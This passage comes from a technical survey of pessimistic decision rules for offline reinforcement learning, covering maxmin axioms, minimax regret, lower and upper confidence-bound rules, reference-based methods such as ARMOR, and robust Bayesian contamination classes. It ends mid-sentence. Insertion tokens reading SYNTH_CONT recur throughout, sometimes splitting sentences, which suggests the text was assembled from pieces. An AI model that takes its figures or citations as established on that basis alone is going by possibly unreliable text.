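
These prices show how the agent acts but not why. Its evidence may limit p to between 0.1 and 0.6. Or its evidence may allow anything from 0 to 0.7, but the agent disregards the ends of that range because it is only moderately cautious. C is the same in both cases, so it mixes belief with attitude. Gilboa and colleagues note that C need not match any set of probabilities that the agent has received or has in mind. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, add that the 1989 model doesn't include the agent's information, so it doesn't justify treating C as a description of that information.

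Offline learning works in the opposite order. A designer chooses a class of models and an error level δ, an algorithm computes a confidence set from the data, and the preferences follow from that set. In the version-space method that Jiang and Xie describe, the designer sets the threshold just loosely enough for the true value functions to remain in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. Ni and colleagues sometimes work backwards, much as the economists do, and derive the sets of models implied by several conservative algorithms, including some that simply restrict value updates to actions supported by the data.

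A credal set can also contain more information than a confidence set, which doesn't limit the relative probabilities of the models in it. Maxmin over a confidence set is therefore Wald's rule applied to those models, and a model that barely qualifies for the set can determine the choice as easily as the one that fits the data best.

The theorem holds in both directions, so an agent that takes a minimum over one fixed set of models satisfies the first five axioms, wherever the set came from. This assurance is modest, but some other cautious rules lack it. For example, suppose a rule scores an act by its average payoff across two models minus twice the standard deviation. An act that pays 1 under one model and 11 under the other has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 5, so it scores −4. The rule violates monotonicity because it ranks this act below a sure 0, even though the act pays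 more under both models.

Another rule in the offline learning literature swaps the minimum and the maximum. It finds the model whose best achievable value is lowest, then chooses the best action in that model. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) calls this rule value-centric pessimism and calls maxmin policy-centric pessimism. Researchers adopted the value-centric rule because a confidence set of optimal value functions gives the value of the best policy in each model, but generally not the value of any other policy.

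Maxmin and the value-centric rule can disagree. In a version of the paper's example, action x pays 1 under one model and 0.49 under the other, while y pays 0 and 0.51. Maxmin chooses x. The value-centric rule selects the second model because its best payoff is only 0.51, and so chooses y. Compared with x, y pays 0.02 more if the second model is true and 1 less if the first is true. Now add an action z that pays 0 under the first model and 1.2 under the second. The first model now has the lower best payoff, so the rule switches from y to x, although z is not chosen. No fixed ranking of actions could produce this switch, so the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms can't support the rule.

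The axioms don't determine which set the agent should use. A set containing one badly wrong model satisfies them, and so does a Bayesian's single prior. The axioms therefore can't show that an agent should be pessimistic, or that an error level of 5% is better than 20%. Two later papers try to connect the set to the agent's evidence.

### Ranking acts together with the evidence

In Gajdos and colleagues' model, the agent ranks pairs (P, f), where f is an act and P represents the evidence as a set of distributions that the agent knows contains the true one. The agent can therefore compare a bet on a well-understood urn with the same bet on a poorly understood one. If its preferences satisfy versions of the maxmin axioms for each P, it scores (P, f) by the lowest expected utility of f over a selected set of distributions φ(P).

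Two more axioms tie φ(P) to the evidence. First, when P contains a single distribution, the agent must judge each act by the lottery it produces under that distribution. Second, if f is at least as good as g under each distribution in P taken alone, f must be at least as good as g given P as a whole. Together these imply that φ(P) lies inside P, so the agent may ignore some distributions that its evidence allows but may not consider any that its evidence excludes.

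The size of φ(P) then measures caution separately from risk aversion. One agent counts as more averse to imprecision than another if it prefers a bet with precise odds whenever the other does. Given a further axiom about mixtures, this holds exactly when the first agent's selected set φ(P) contains the second's for every P, whatever their utility functions.

Stronger axioms lead to the formula

φ(P) = (1 − ε){s(P)} + εP,

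which shrinks P towards a central point s(P). For an interval, s(P) is the midpoint. An ε of 0 gives expected utility and an ε of 1 gives the full worst case, as in Ellsberg's rule with ε = 1 − ρ. For the interval from 0.1 to 0.6, the selected set runs from 0.35 − 0.25ε to 0.35 + 0.25ε. The agent chooses New if ε is below about 0.31, Hedge if it is between 0.31 and 0.6, and Keep if it is higher. Three agents with the same evidence and the same utilities can therefore make three different choices without violating any of the axioms.

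For offline learning, this explains how to choose once the set is given, but not how to construct the set from data. The agent knows that P contains the truth, whereas a confidence set may miss it. A confidence set also depends on how well each model fits the data, which P doesn't record.

### Completing a unanimous ranking

Gilboa and colleagues call a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. An act f is objectively at least as good as g when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in C. This unanimity rule comes from the economist Truman Bewley, and it often leaves acts unranked. At p = 0.1, Keep is better than Hedge and Hedge is better than New, but at p = 0.6 the order is reversed, so the rule can't rank any two of them.

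The agent still has to act, so it needs a second, complete ranking. The paper assumes that this ranking is transitive and continuous, and connects it to the unanimous one with two axioms:

- **Consistency:** if f is objectively at least as good as g, the agent finds f at least as good as g.
- **Default to Certainty:** if g is not objectively at least as good as a constant act f, the agent strictly prefers f.

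The complete ranking must then be maxmin over the same set C. Hedge's expected value is at least 37.5 under every p in C, so by Consistency Hedge is at least as good as a sure 37.5. Any higher sure amount is better than Hedge by default. Hedge is therefore worth exactly 37.5, its lowest expected value, and New is worth 28 for the same reason. Certainty independence and uncertainty aversion follow from these assumptions, so the theorem doesn't need them as axioms.

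*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) describes the resulting rule as a way to use a panel of experts. If all the experts prefer one policy, the decision-maker adopts it. Otherwise, the decision-maker judges each policy by the forecast of the expert most pessimistic about it.

This argument suits offline learning better than the 1989 theorem because C can represent the evidence from the start. A designer can treat the unanimous ranking as what the data establish, and pessimism as a policy for the remaining comparisons. But the argument relies heavily on Default to Certainty. An agent that follows this axiom takes a sure 30 over New, whose expected value is between 28 and 68, so it gives up a possible gain of 38 to avoid a possible shortfall of 2. Gilboa and colleagues describe a slightly weaker version of the axiom as much more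 demanding than Consistency. Without any such axiom, a maxmin agent may use any closed and convex subset of C, including a single distribution. For example, a Bayesian with p = 0.35 completes the same unanimous ranking and also satisfies Consistency, but chooses New.

Default to Certainty also favors sure payoffs rather than existing practice. The axiom favors Keep only because its payoff is known from people's records. It would favor a new act with a sure payoff of 41 over Keep, and it does not protect a current practice whose results are uncertain.

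### The error level as a dial for caution

The data alone don't determine which models belong in the set. Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, like the significance level in a statistical test. For a confidence set, the subjective choice is the error level δ, which bounds how often the method would produce a set that excludes the true model over repeated datasets. It is not the agent's probability that the true model lies outside the set it computed.

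Changing δ can change the choice without changing any estimate. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.60 over 100 samples and arm B has averaged 0.75 over 20. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives lower bounds of 0.464 for A and 0.446 for B, so the agent picks A. At δ = 0.2, the bounds are 0.493 and 0.510, so it picks B. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.2 shrinks the margin subtracted from each average to 79% of its former size. An agent that kept δ at 0.05 but subtracted only 79% of each margin would make the same choices, so an observer couldn't tell from the choices alone whether an agent has a looser standard of evidence or a milder attitude to ambiguity.

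The degree of pessimism is easier to see in Cohen and Hutter's agent, which has an explicit belief distribution over models. A parameter β sets its pessimism, because the agent takes the worst case over the most probable models that together account for at least a share β of its belief. Suppose it gives M1 a probability of 0.93 and M2 a probability of 0.07. With β = 0.9, the agent considers only M1 and chooses New. With the same beliefs and β = 0.95, it has to include M2 and chooses Keep, which is worth 40, even though New has an expected value of 94.4 by the agent's own beliefs.

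A designer might reasonably want to raise δ when more is at stake. But multiplying every payoff by 100 would then make the agent switch from B to A, which would violate certainty independence because only the scale has changed. The designer can either keep δ fixed across decisions or give up the axiom.

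## Minimax regret and what it says about pessimism

Changing the error level makes a maxmin agent more or less cautious, but the agent still judges each act only by its lowest value. Savage objected to this in a 1951 review of Wald's book. He thought the rule was far too pessimistic when applied to payoffs and could lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they could collect.

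Suppose the agent choosing between Keep, Hedge and New can first run a test that reveals which model is true but lowers its payoff by 1. Testing and then taking the better act yields 99 under M1 and 39 under M2. Wald's rule rejects the test because 39 is less than the 40 that Keep guarantees. It would reject the test however small the reduction, since no information can raise the payoff under M2 above 40. Maxmin over the credal set is less extreme. Because p is at least 0.1, testing has an expected payoff of at least 46 before the reduction, so the agent would accept a reduction of up to 6.

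### The regret table

Savage proposed comparing each act with the best act available in the same state. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, define the regret of act f in state s, given a menu M of available acts, as

( max over g in M of u(g(s)) ) − u(f(s)).

Minimax regret selects the act whose largest regret is smallest. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it for elected officials, who may have to justify a decision after everyone knows how it turned out.

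In the running example, the best act pays 100 under M1 and 40 under M2.

| Act | Regret under M1 | Regret under M2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Hedge | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| New | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Minimax regret selects New, which Wald's rule ranks last. New could leave the agent 20 worse off than Keep, but Keep could leave it 60 worse off than New. The agent would also buy the test at any price below 20, because the regret from testing equals the price under either model.

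Randomizing lowers the largest regret further. If the agent takes New with probability 7/11 and Hedge with probability 4/11, its expected regret is about 14.5 under both models. No mixture can guarantee less, because when p = 3/11, New and Hedge each have an expected regret of about 14.5 and Keep has 16.4. Every mixture therefore has a regret of at least 14.5 under one of the models.

With a credal set, the natural extension is to judge each act by its highest expected regret over the set. For p between 0.1 and 0.6, this is 36 for Keep, 26 for Hedge and 18 for New, so New is again the best choice. An ambiguity-neutral Bayesian, who uses a single prior, ranks acts the same way by expected regret as by expected payoff. An act's expected regret is then the expected payoff from taking the best act in each state, minus the act's own expected payoff, and the first term is the same for every act.

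### An unused option can change the choice

Adding a fourth act, Reverse, that yields 0 under M1 and 90 under M2 raises the best payoff under M2 from 40 to 90. The regret of each of the other three acts under M2 therefore rises by 50.

| Act | Regret under M1 | Regret under M2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Hedge | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| New | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Reverse | 100 | 0 | 100 |

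Adding Reverse moves the choice from New to Hedge, even though the agent doesn't take Reverse. The same happens when the credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.6. A new act changes the regrets of the existing acts only if it does better than all of them in some state.

An agent that can randomize would choose Reverse with probability 7/17 and New with probability 10/17. Its choice among the old acts still changes, because it no longer gives Hedge any probability.

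### What each rule gives up

This menu dependence violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option the agent doesn't choose not change its choice. Maxmin satisfies this condition because an act's lowest expected utility doesn't depend on the other acts. But maxmin is sensitive to something else that arguably shouldn't matter.

Suppose someone promises the agent a bonus of 60 if M2 is true, whichever act it chooses. The lowest payoffs become 40 for Keep, 60 for Hedge and 80 for New, so Wald's rule switches from Keep to New. The regrets don't change, because the bonus also raises the best payoff under M2 by 60. Mixing each act half and half with an act that pays 0 under M1 and 60 under M2 halves these payoffs and regrets, so each rule ranks the acts as it does with the bonus. Minimax regret therefore satisfies full independence, provided every act on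 the menu is mixed in the same way, while maxmin satisfies only certainty independence.

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), published as a book chapter in 1954, was an early axiomatic comparison of such rules. Maxmin violates the chapter's axiom that a bonus like this must not change the ranking of acts, and minimax regret violates its axiom that adding a new act must not change the ranking of the old ones. In 2008, Takashi Hayashi gave axioms for a version of minimax regret with a set of priors.

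In *Statistical Decisions under Ambiguity* (2011), Stoye gave a unified set of axioms for these rules in a setting close to offline learning, where each model assigns known probabilities to outcomes but the models themselves have no given probabilities. The full von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom selects minimax regret over maxmin. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, also from 2011, Stoye used failures of the independence of irrelevant alternatives to identify ambiguity from behavior. By that measure, an agent perceives ambiguity when unchosen options affect its choices.

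Full independence prevents minimax regret from producing the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. The two pairs of bets differ only in the shared outcome on yellow, which doesn't affect any regrets, so minimax regret must treat the pairs alike. If the state is the number of black balls and the payoff is the chance of winning, every bet has a largest regret of 1/3, and the agent is indifferent within both pairs. *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* lists minimax regret among the familiar rules that don't produce the common choices. An agent can therefore plan for the worst case without being ambiguity averse in Ellsberg's sense.

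Neither violation seems clearly worse. An outsider could steer a regret-minimizing agent by offering it options it won't take, or steer a maxmin agent by promising it bonuses that don't depend on what it does. A better achievable result is relevant if the agent's task is to come close to the best achievable result, but not if only the payoff matters. The menu also shrinks as the agent's actions rule out plans, which affects whether the agent sticks to a plan.

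### Optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examines whether minimax regret favors pessimistic learning. In its problem, a learner must pick one of k arms, given nᵢ samples from each arm i. The true means lie between 0 and 1, and the noise is comparable to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A rule's regret is the best arm's mean minus the mean of the arm it picks, averaged over the datasets the learner might receive. The worst case is over every possible set of arms, so the criterion applies to a rule before any data come in. By contrast, the regret table for Keep, Hedge and New covers only models that the data have left open.

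They studied rules that pick the arm with the highest index,

μ̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ,

where μ̂ᵢ is the arm's average reward. A negative α gives an LCB rule and α = 0 gives the greedy rule. A positive α gives an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, the optimistic kind that online learners use to explore. If arm A has averaged 0.60 over 100 samples and arm B has averaged 0.75 over 4, the learner picks A when α is below −0.375 and B when it is higher.

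Xiao and colleagues first proved that every rule has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of samples of the least-sampled arm. The bound is somewhat higher when many arms have about equally few samples. The proof uses the fact that a rule's worst-case regret is at least its average regret under any prior. For example, suppose the learner knows that one arm is worth 0.5, while another, with a single sample, is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Its best rule is to pick the uncertain arm when the sample is above 0.5. With normal noise, this choice is wrong 31% of the time and has a regret of 0.5 each time it is wrong, so no rule can have a worst-case regret below about 0.15.

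They then proved that every index rule with α between −β and β comes close to this limit, where β = √(2 ln(k/δ)) and δ is a suitably small error level. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average is within β/√nᵢ of its true mean. The adjustment adds at most the same error, so every index is within 2β/√n_min of its arm's true mean. Since the chosen arm has the highest index, its mean is at most 4β/√n_min below the best. This matches the lower limit up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, whether the rule is optimistic, greedy, pessimistic, or even optimistic about some arms and pessimistic about others.

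The rules tie partly because the standard is loose. When one arm has a single sample, the lower limit on regret is about 0.15 and no rule's regret can exceed 1, so even a rule that ignores the data is within a factor of seven of the best possible. Offline learners often have very little data on some actions, and in those cases the theorem hardly separates good rules from bad ones.

### Which problems suit which rule

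On individual problems, the rules behave very differently. Let Δᵢ be the gap between arm i's mean and the best arm's. The LCB rule's regret is at most

min over i of [ Δᵢ + √( 8 ln(k/δ) / nᵢ ) ] + δ,

which is small if the data include many samples of at least one good arm. For the UCB rule, the bound replaces nᵢ with the smallest number of samples among the arms worse than i. It is small if there is a good arm and the learner has plenty of data on everything worse. The greedy rule's bound requires both conditions.

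Xiao and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 arms whose means were spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each rule 500 times on each dataset. The LCB rule did best when 30% of the samples came from either the best arm or the tenth best, and the rest were spread evenly over the other arms. The UCB rule did best when the data contained very few samples of the best arm, or of the ten best. With such data, pessimism leads the learner to choose a mediocre arm with many samples, while optimism leads it to choose a good arm with few.

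The conditions that favor optimism are rarer. Suppose m of the k arms, chosen uniformly at random, have unlimited data and the others have one sample each. The LCB rule then has a better bound than the UCB rule with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. That minimum is 50% when k = 2 and m = 1, but 99.6% when k = 10 and m = 5. In simulations with up to 10,000 problems for each number of arms, the share on which the LCB rule did best approached 100% as the number of arms grew.

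This seems a better practical argument for pessimism than the minimax theorem is against it. It treats all patterns of coverage as equally likely, which is the kind of prior that minimax reasoning is supposed to avoid. But if competent people generated the data, good arms should be better covered than bad ones, which would favor pessimism even more.

### No rule is nearly best everywhere

For online learning, theorists have a stricter standard called instance optimality, which requires a rule to do about as well on each problem as any reasonable rule could. Xiao and colleagues proved that no offline rule can meet it, even with two arms. They counted a rule as reasonable if its worst-case regret is within a factor c of the minimum. For any rule, there is a problem on which its regret exceeds that of some reasonable rule by a factor of at least

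n_min / (n_min + 4) × exp( b²/4 + b√n_min/4 ),

where b increases with c. With b = 2 and 100 samples of the less-sampled arm, the factor is about 390, and it grows without limit as the data grow.

The proof uses two mirror-image problems, one in which arm 1 is better and one in which arm 2 is better. On each problem, a rule tilted towards the better arm does extremely well, but no single rule can match that performance on both. The greedy rule is the best compromise, and even its regret is many times larger than that of the rule tilted towards the better arm.

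However, these are ratios between tiny numbers. With 100 samples of each arm, the arms in the proof have means of 1 and 0, and the greedy rule picks the wrong arm in fewer than one in a trillion datasets. The rule with the right tilt picks the wrong arm tens of thousands of times less often, but no designer would care about the difference. The theorem rules out a certain kind of optimality proof, but the simulations are better evidence that the choice between optimism and pessimism matters in practice.

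### A criterion that favors pessimism

Xiao and colleagues did find a standard by which pessimism does better. They divide a rule's regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the learner already knows which arm is best. The LCB rule's worst-case ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of samples. For some sequences of datasets, the greedy and UCB rules exceed this limit by an unbounded factor.

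The difficulty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples of the best arm. A regret of 0.1 therefore counts about 50 times as much when the best arm has 10,000 samples as when it has 4. Like the measure Jin and colleagues used for pessimistic value iteration, this one gives the most weight to problems on which pessimism does well. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a characterization of pessimism, saying that it helps when the data are informative about the best arm's value.

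A designer may still have good reason to want that property. Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, study a learner that acts repeatedly but sees only the rewards of another policy running alongside it. They accept that pessimism may have no special role under plain minimax regret, but find it effective for guarantees that depend on coverage. Their algorithm estimates an action's reward by dividing the observed reward by the sum of a small constant and the other policy's probability of taking that action. The constant makes the estimates too low on average, especially for actions the other policy rarely takes.

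Suppose the other policy takes a good action 90% of the time and its rarest action 0.1% of the time. The standard algorithm omits the constant, and its known bound depends on the rarest action even when the comparison is with the good one. Ignoring constant factors, that bound is about 30 times as large as the pessimistic algorithm's bound against the good action. So pessimism can still be useful to a designer who measures success by regret, if the goal is to match well-covered policies.

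### Return and regret have different worst cases

Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replied that Xiao and colleagues had judged rules by a goal they weren't designed for. The LCB rule is pessimistic about return, not about regret. For online learners the two goals are equivalent, because exploration can eventually settle which model is true, and under a single model regret is just a constant minus return. An offline learner may never find out which model is true. Its largest regret is

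max over m in 𝓜 of ( J*(m) − J(π, m) ),

where J*(m) is the best return that any policy could get under model m. Return is lowest in models where the policy does badly, even if every other policy would do as badly. Regret is highest in models where some other policy would do much better.

The two goals can favor different arms given the same intervals. At an error level of 5%, arm A with an average of 0.60 over 100 samples has a mean between 0.464 and 0.736, and arm B with an average of 0.75 over 20 samples has a mean between 0.446 and 1. The LCB rule picks A because its lower limit is higher by 0.018. But A could be as much as 0.536 worse than B, while B could be at most 0.290 worse than A, so minimax regret picks B. With two arms, minimax regret always picks the interval with the higher midpoint. Jiang and Xie give an example in which two arms tie on regret and a coin flip between them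 halves it, although worst-case return favors one of them. Intervals of 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.8 would produce the same result.

The disagreement can disappear when the learner knows little about several arms. If we add an untried arm C, whose mean could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the learner could miss out on an arm worth 1 whether it picks A or B. The largest regrets are 0.536 for A, 0.554 for B and 1 for C, so minimax regret switches to A. Whenever at least two arms have an upper limit of 1, a learner that must pick a single arm minimizes its largest regret by picking the one with the highest lower bound, as the LCB rule does. Minimax regret therefore isn't always bolder than maxmin, and it may be just as cautious in a problem with many untried actions.

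Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that neither goal is better, since each is optimal by definition for someone who wants that guarantee. Jiang and Xie likewise say that theorists should generally analyze an algorithm by the performance measure it uses. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the minimax theorem shows that pessimistic algorithms fail at their own task. But it gives no reason to adopt worst-case return as the goal, and a designer who cares about missed opportunities can reasonably reject that goal.

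Using data at all is also hard to justify by worst-case return. If Xiao and colleagues had judged rules by it before any data came in, the worst problem would have been one in which every arm is worth 0, and every rule would have tied at 0, including one that ignores its data. Savage made much the same complaint. The LCB rule maximizes worst-case return only after the data have narrowed the set of models, so using a confidence set needs some other justification.

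### Return relative to a baseline

Scoring each policy by its lowest advantage over a reference policy gives a third objective:

max over π of ( min over m in 𝓜 of [ J(π, m) − J(π_ref, m) ] ).

As with regret, the benchmark's value depends on the model, but here the benchmark is always the same reference policy. A policy that maximizes this objective is guaranteed to be no worse than the reference under any model in the set. Bhardwaj and colleagues built the ARMOR algorithm on this objective. The learner searches for a policy with the largest advantage over the reference, while an adversary searches the models that fit the data for one that makes this advantage smallest.

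The guarantee holds for any set of models that contains the true one, however large, and the reference need not be the policy that produced the data. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1, but the data contain only moves to the left. Ordinary offline methods learn to go left. If the reference always goes right, the adversary can choose a model in which going right earns a high reward, so the learner must also go right to avoid doing worse than the reference. This works out well because the reference happens to be good. The learner would also have followed it if the rightmost cell had given no reward.

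If ARMOR's set of models is no larger than needed, its loss against any comparator policy shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data, provided the data cover both the comparator and the reference. If the set is too large, ARMOR's objective tends to select the reference policy, whereas maximizing worst-case return may select a worse one. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about an algorithm that uses the data-collecting policy as its reference. In theory, it does no worse than that policy at any setting of its pessimism parameter, while methods based on absolute return need a well-chosen setting. This is useful in practice because an offline learner can't test different settings in the real environment.

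Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the guarantee on 14 datasets from simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. The reference imitated an expert and often took actions that the data didn't cover. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and clearly better on five. On 12 of the 14, the reference was better than what ARMOR had learned without a reference. "No worse" only meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient test when results are noisy. The guarantee can also fail if training doesn't find a sufficiently bad model, which deep learning doesn't ensure.

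A strong guarantee against doing worse than a reference policy can leave little room for improvement. ARMOR strictly improves on its reference only if some policy is better under every model in the set. In the running example, no act is better than any other under both models, so the agent stays with its reference, whether that is Keep, Hedge or New. More generally, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that ARMOR can't improve on a policy that is optimal under at least one model in the set, even if that model is wildly optimistic. It also can't improve on the policies that maximize worst-case return or minimize worst-case regret.

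The choice of reference can therefore determine which objective the agent pursues. Keep yields 40 under both models, so measuring the other acts against it subtracts 40 from their payoffs and gives the same ranking as maxmin. Jiang and Xie note that a fixed reference can't reproduce regret, because regret's benchmark is a different policy in different models. A designer can still use the minimax-regret policy as ARMOR's reference, and ARMOR will then find no guaranteed improvement on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues say this is not a defect of the algorithm. Offline data can leave uncertainty that nothing will resolve, so the designer has to choose among incompatible goals, and in ARMOR does so by choosing the reference. An existing policy that people already trust is a natural reference, but if none exists, the objective can't supply one.

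## Robust Bayesian analysis and degrees of pessimism

Maxmin and minimax regret both choose by looking at an extreme case. Statisticians who distrust their priors often start more modestly, by checking whether the doubt affects the decision at all. This approach is called robust Bayesian analysis, and *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 1994) defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) quotes Berger's demanding standard that an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data would lead to roughly the same one.

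The analyst states a class of priors, updates each one on the data by Bayes' rule, and reports the range of answers. If the same act is best across the whole range, the analyst recommends it. Otherwise the analyst can collect more data, narrow the class, permit several acts, or adopt a further rule to choose among them.

In the running example, the class contains every p from 0.1 to 0.6. Suppose the agent observes something that is four times as likely under M1 as under M2. The interval for p moves to about 0.31 to 0.86. New is best whenever p is above 0.27, so it is now best under every prior in the class, and the agent can choose it whatever its attitude to ambiguity. If the observation were only twice as likely under M1, the interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.75, and New would be best under some priors but not others.

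The 2014 paper *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* calls this kind of analysis global. Local methods measure how fast an answer changes as the prior moves slightly. New's expected payoff rises by 0.8 for each percentage point added to p, and Hedge's rises by 0.25, so New is about three times as sensitive to the prior.

### Gamma-minimax, before and after the data

The best-known further rule is Gamma-minimax, where Γ stands for the class of priors. It selects the decision rule δ that solves

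min over δ of ( max over π in Γ of r(π, δ) ),

where r(π, δ) is the expected loss of δ under the prior π. *Γ-Minimax*, a survey chapter from 2000, places it between Bayesian and minimax methods. If Γ contains a single prior, the rule is ordinary Bayesian choice, and if Γ contains all priors, it is Wald's rule.

The analyst can apply the worst-case criterion before the data arrive, to complete plans for responding to them, or afterwards, to the available actions under the updated priors. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example in which the two versions disagree. An official can approve a policy, which yields its effect θ in the target population, or reject it, which yields 0. In an earlier study population the effect was −2 or 2, with equal probability, and θ lies within 1 of that figure. The official believes θ is zero on average. Under each prior in the class, the average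 θ is therefore −t if the study effect was −2 and t if it was 2, for some t between 1 and 3.

Approving the policy in all cases has an expected payoff of 0 under every one of these priors, the same as rejection. But if the official takes the worst case only after learning the study effect, the worst expected payoff from approving is −3 if the effect was −2, and 1 if it was 2. These average −1, so approving in all cases looks worse than rejecting. The −3 comes from the prior with t = 3 and the 1 from the prior with t = 1, and no single prior in the class gives both.

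Lim recommends the after-the-data version only for classes in which this mixing creates no new priors, such as the class of all distributions of θ within 1 of the study effect. Offline learners also take their worst case after seeing the data, so a designer who starts from a set of priors should check for the same problem.

### Contaminating a prior

Everything so far depends on which priors are in the class. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) lists Berger's criteria for the class. It should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and usable in many dimensions. These criteria often conflict. The class of all priors is large enough, but after updating it usually still allows a probability to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

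Pericchi also distinguishes two ways to understand a class of priors. In Berger's tradition, every member should itself be a sensible prior. In the other tradition, which includes Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, the upper and lower probabilities of the whole class represent what the agent believes, and individual members need not be sensible. Walley proved that an agent can be coherent without having precise probabilities.

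The contamination class starts from one base prior π₀ and allows for a share ε of error:

Γ = { (1 − ε)π₀ + εq : q in 𝒬 },

where 𝒬 is the set of possible contaminants. If 𝒬 contains every distribution, the worst q puts all its weight on the model in which the act does worst. The lowest expected utility of an act f is then

(1 − ε) × E[u(f)] + ε × (lowest payoff of f),

with the expectation taken under π₀. Maxmin over this class is therefore Ellsberg's rule, with ε = 1 − ρ and a set that contains every distribution. Taking p = 0.35 as the base prior gives the following scores.

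| Act | Expected payoff at p = 0.35 | Lowest payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hedge | 43.75 | 35 | 43.75 − 8.75ε |
| New | 48 | 20 | 48 − 28ε |

The agent chooses New until ε reaches about 0.22, then Hedge until about 0.43, and Keep after that. The main weakness is that the lowest payoff may come from an absurd model. If 𝒬 includes a model in which New has a payoff of −10,000, even an ε of 0.01 lowers New's score by about 100.

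A learner can also let ε shrink as data accumulate. Walley's 1996 model for count data does this by adding s imaginary observations with unknown results to the n real ones, so ε = s/(n + s). Suppose arm A has paid out on 60 of 100 pulls and arm B on 3 of 4. With s = 2, their worst-case estimates are 60/102 = 0.588 and 3/6 = 0.5, and the learner picks A. With s = 1, the estimates are 60/101 = 0.594 and 3/5 = 0.6, and it picks B. The resulting penalty resembles the count-based penalties of offline learning, but it shrinks as 1/n, while Hoeffding's margin shrinks as 1/√n.

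### When the data conflict with the base prior

Updating a contaminated prior also updates the share of the contaminant. If the data are k times as probable under the contaminant as under the base prior, the contaminant's share rises from ε to

εk / (1 − ε + εk).

With ε = 0.05, the share rises to about 10% when k is 2 and to 84% when k is 100. Pericchi notes that classes built around a base prior become less precise when the data conflict with that prior. This is often desirable, because the conflict is a reason to trust the prior less.

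If the class of contaminants is rich enough, the range of posterior probabilities becomes far too wide. Suppose the base prior says that a coin is fair, and the agent sees 20 flips. Some contaminant assigns probability 1 to that exact sequence, so k = 2²⁰, or about a million, and a prior share of 5% becomes a posterior share of 99.998%. One such contaminant predicts heads on the next flip and another predicts tails. The agent's probability of heads on the next flip therefore ranges from almost 0 to almost 1, even if the 20 flips looked ordinary.

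Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, trace the general problem to the analyst finding the worst priors after seeing the data, which may have been extremely improbable under some priors in the class. One remedy is to restrict the contaminants, for example to symmetric distributions with a single peak. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, also studied using only the prior in the class that makes the data most probable. In the coin example, this method would select a contaminant that predicted the sequence, so it needs a restricted class too.

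A pessimistic learner faces the same difficulty when it uses a neural network that can fit any dataset. If the set of models includes every model that fits the data, the worst case away from the data can be almost anything.

### Weighing the worst case against the best

Contamination sets the worst case against an average. The α-maxmin rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, sets it against the best case. It scores an act by

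α × (its lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected utility).

An α of 1 gives maxmin and an α of 0 gives pure optimism. With p between 0.1 and 0.6, Hedge scores 50 − 12.5α and New scores 68 − 40α. The agent chooses New when α is below about 0.65, Hedge when α is between that and 0.80, and Keep when α is above 0.80.

In offline learning, this produces index rules like those that Xiao and colleagues compared. If an arm's interval is its estimate plus or minus a margin, its score is

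estimate + (1 − 2α) × margin.

This is the LCB rule at α = 1, the greedy rule at α = 1/2 and the UCB rule at α = 0. Setting α = 0.75 subtracts half the margin, which Buckman and colleagues' analysis would allow.

The rule's main weakness is that it uses only the two ends of the range. An act that does badly under nearly every prior in the set can tie with one that does well under nearly every prior. A low α can also favor options the agent knows less about. For example, if arm A has an interval from 0.464 to 0.736 and an untried arm has an interval from 0 to 1, the agent picks the untried arm whenever α is below about 0.36.

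Choices alone don't reveal what α measures, and the same is true of the error level of a confidence set. With only two models, α = 0.7 and an interval for p of 0.1 to 0.6 lead to the same choices as full pessimism with an interval of 0.25 to 0.45.

### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, designed a rule that separates ambiguity from the agent's attitude to it. The agent has a subjective probability μ(m) for each model m and scores an act by

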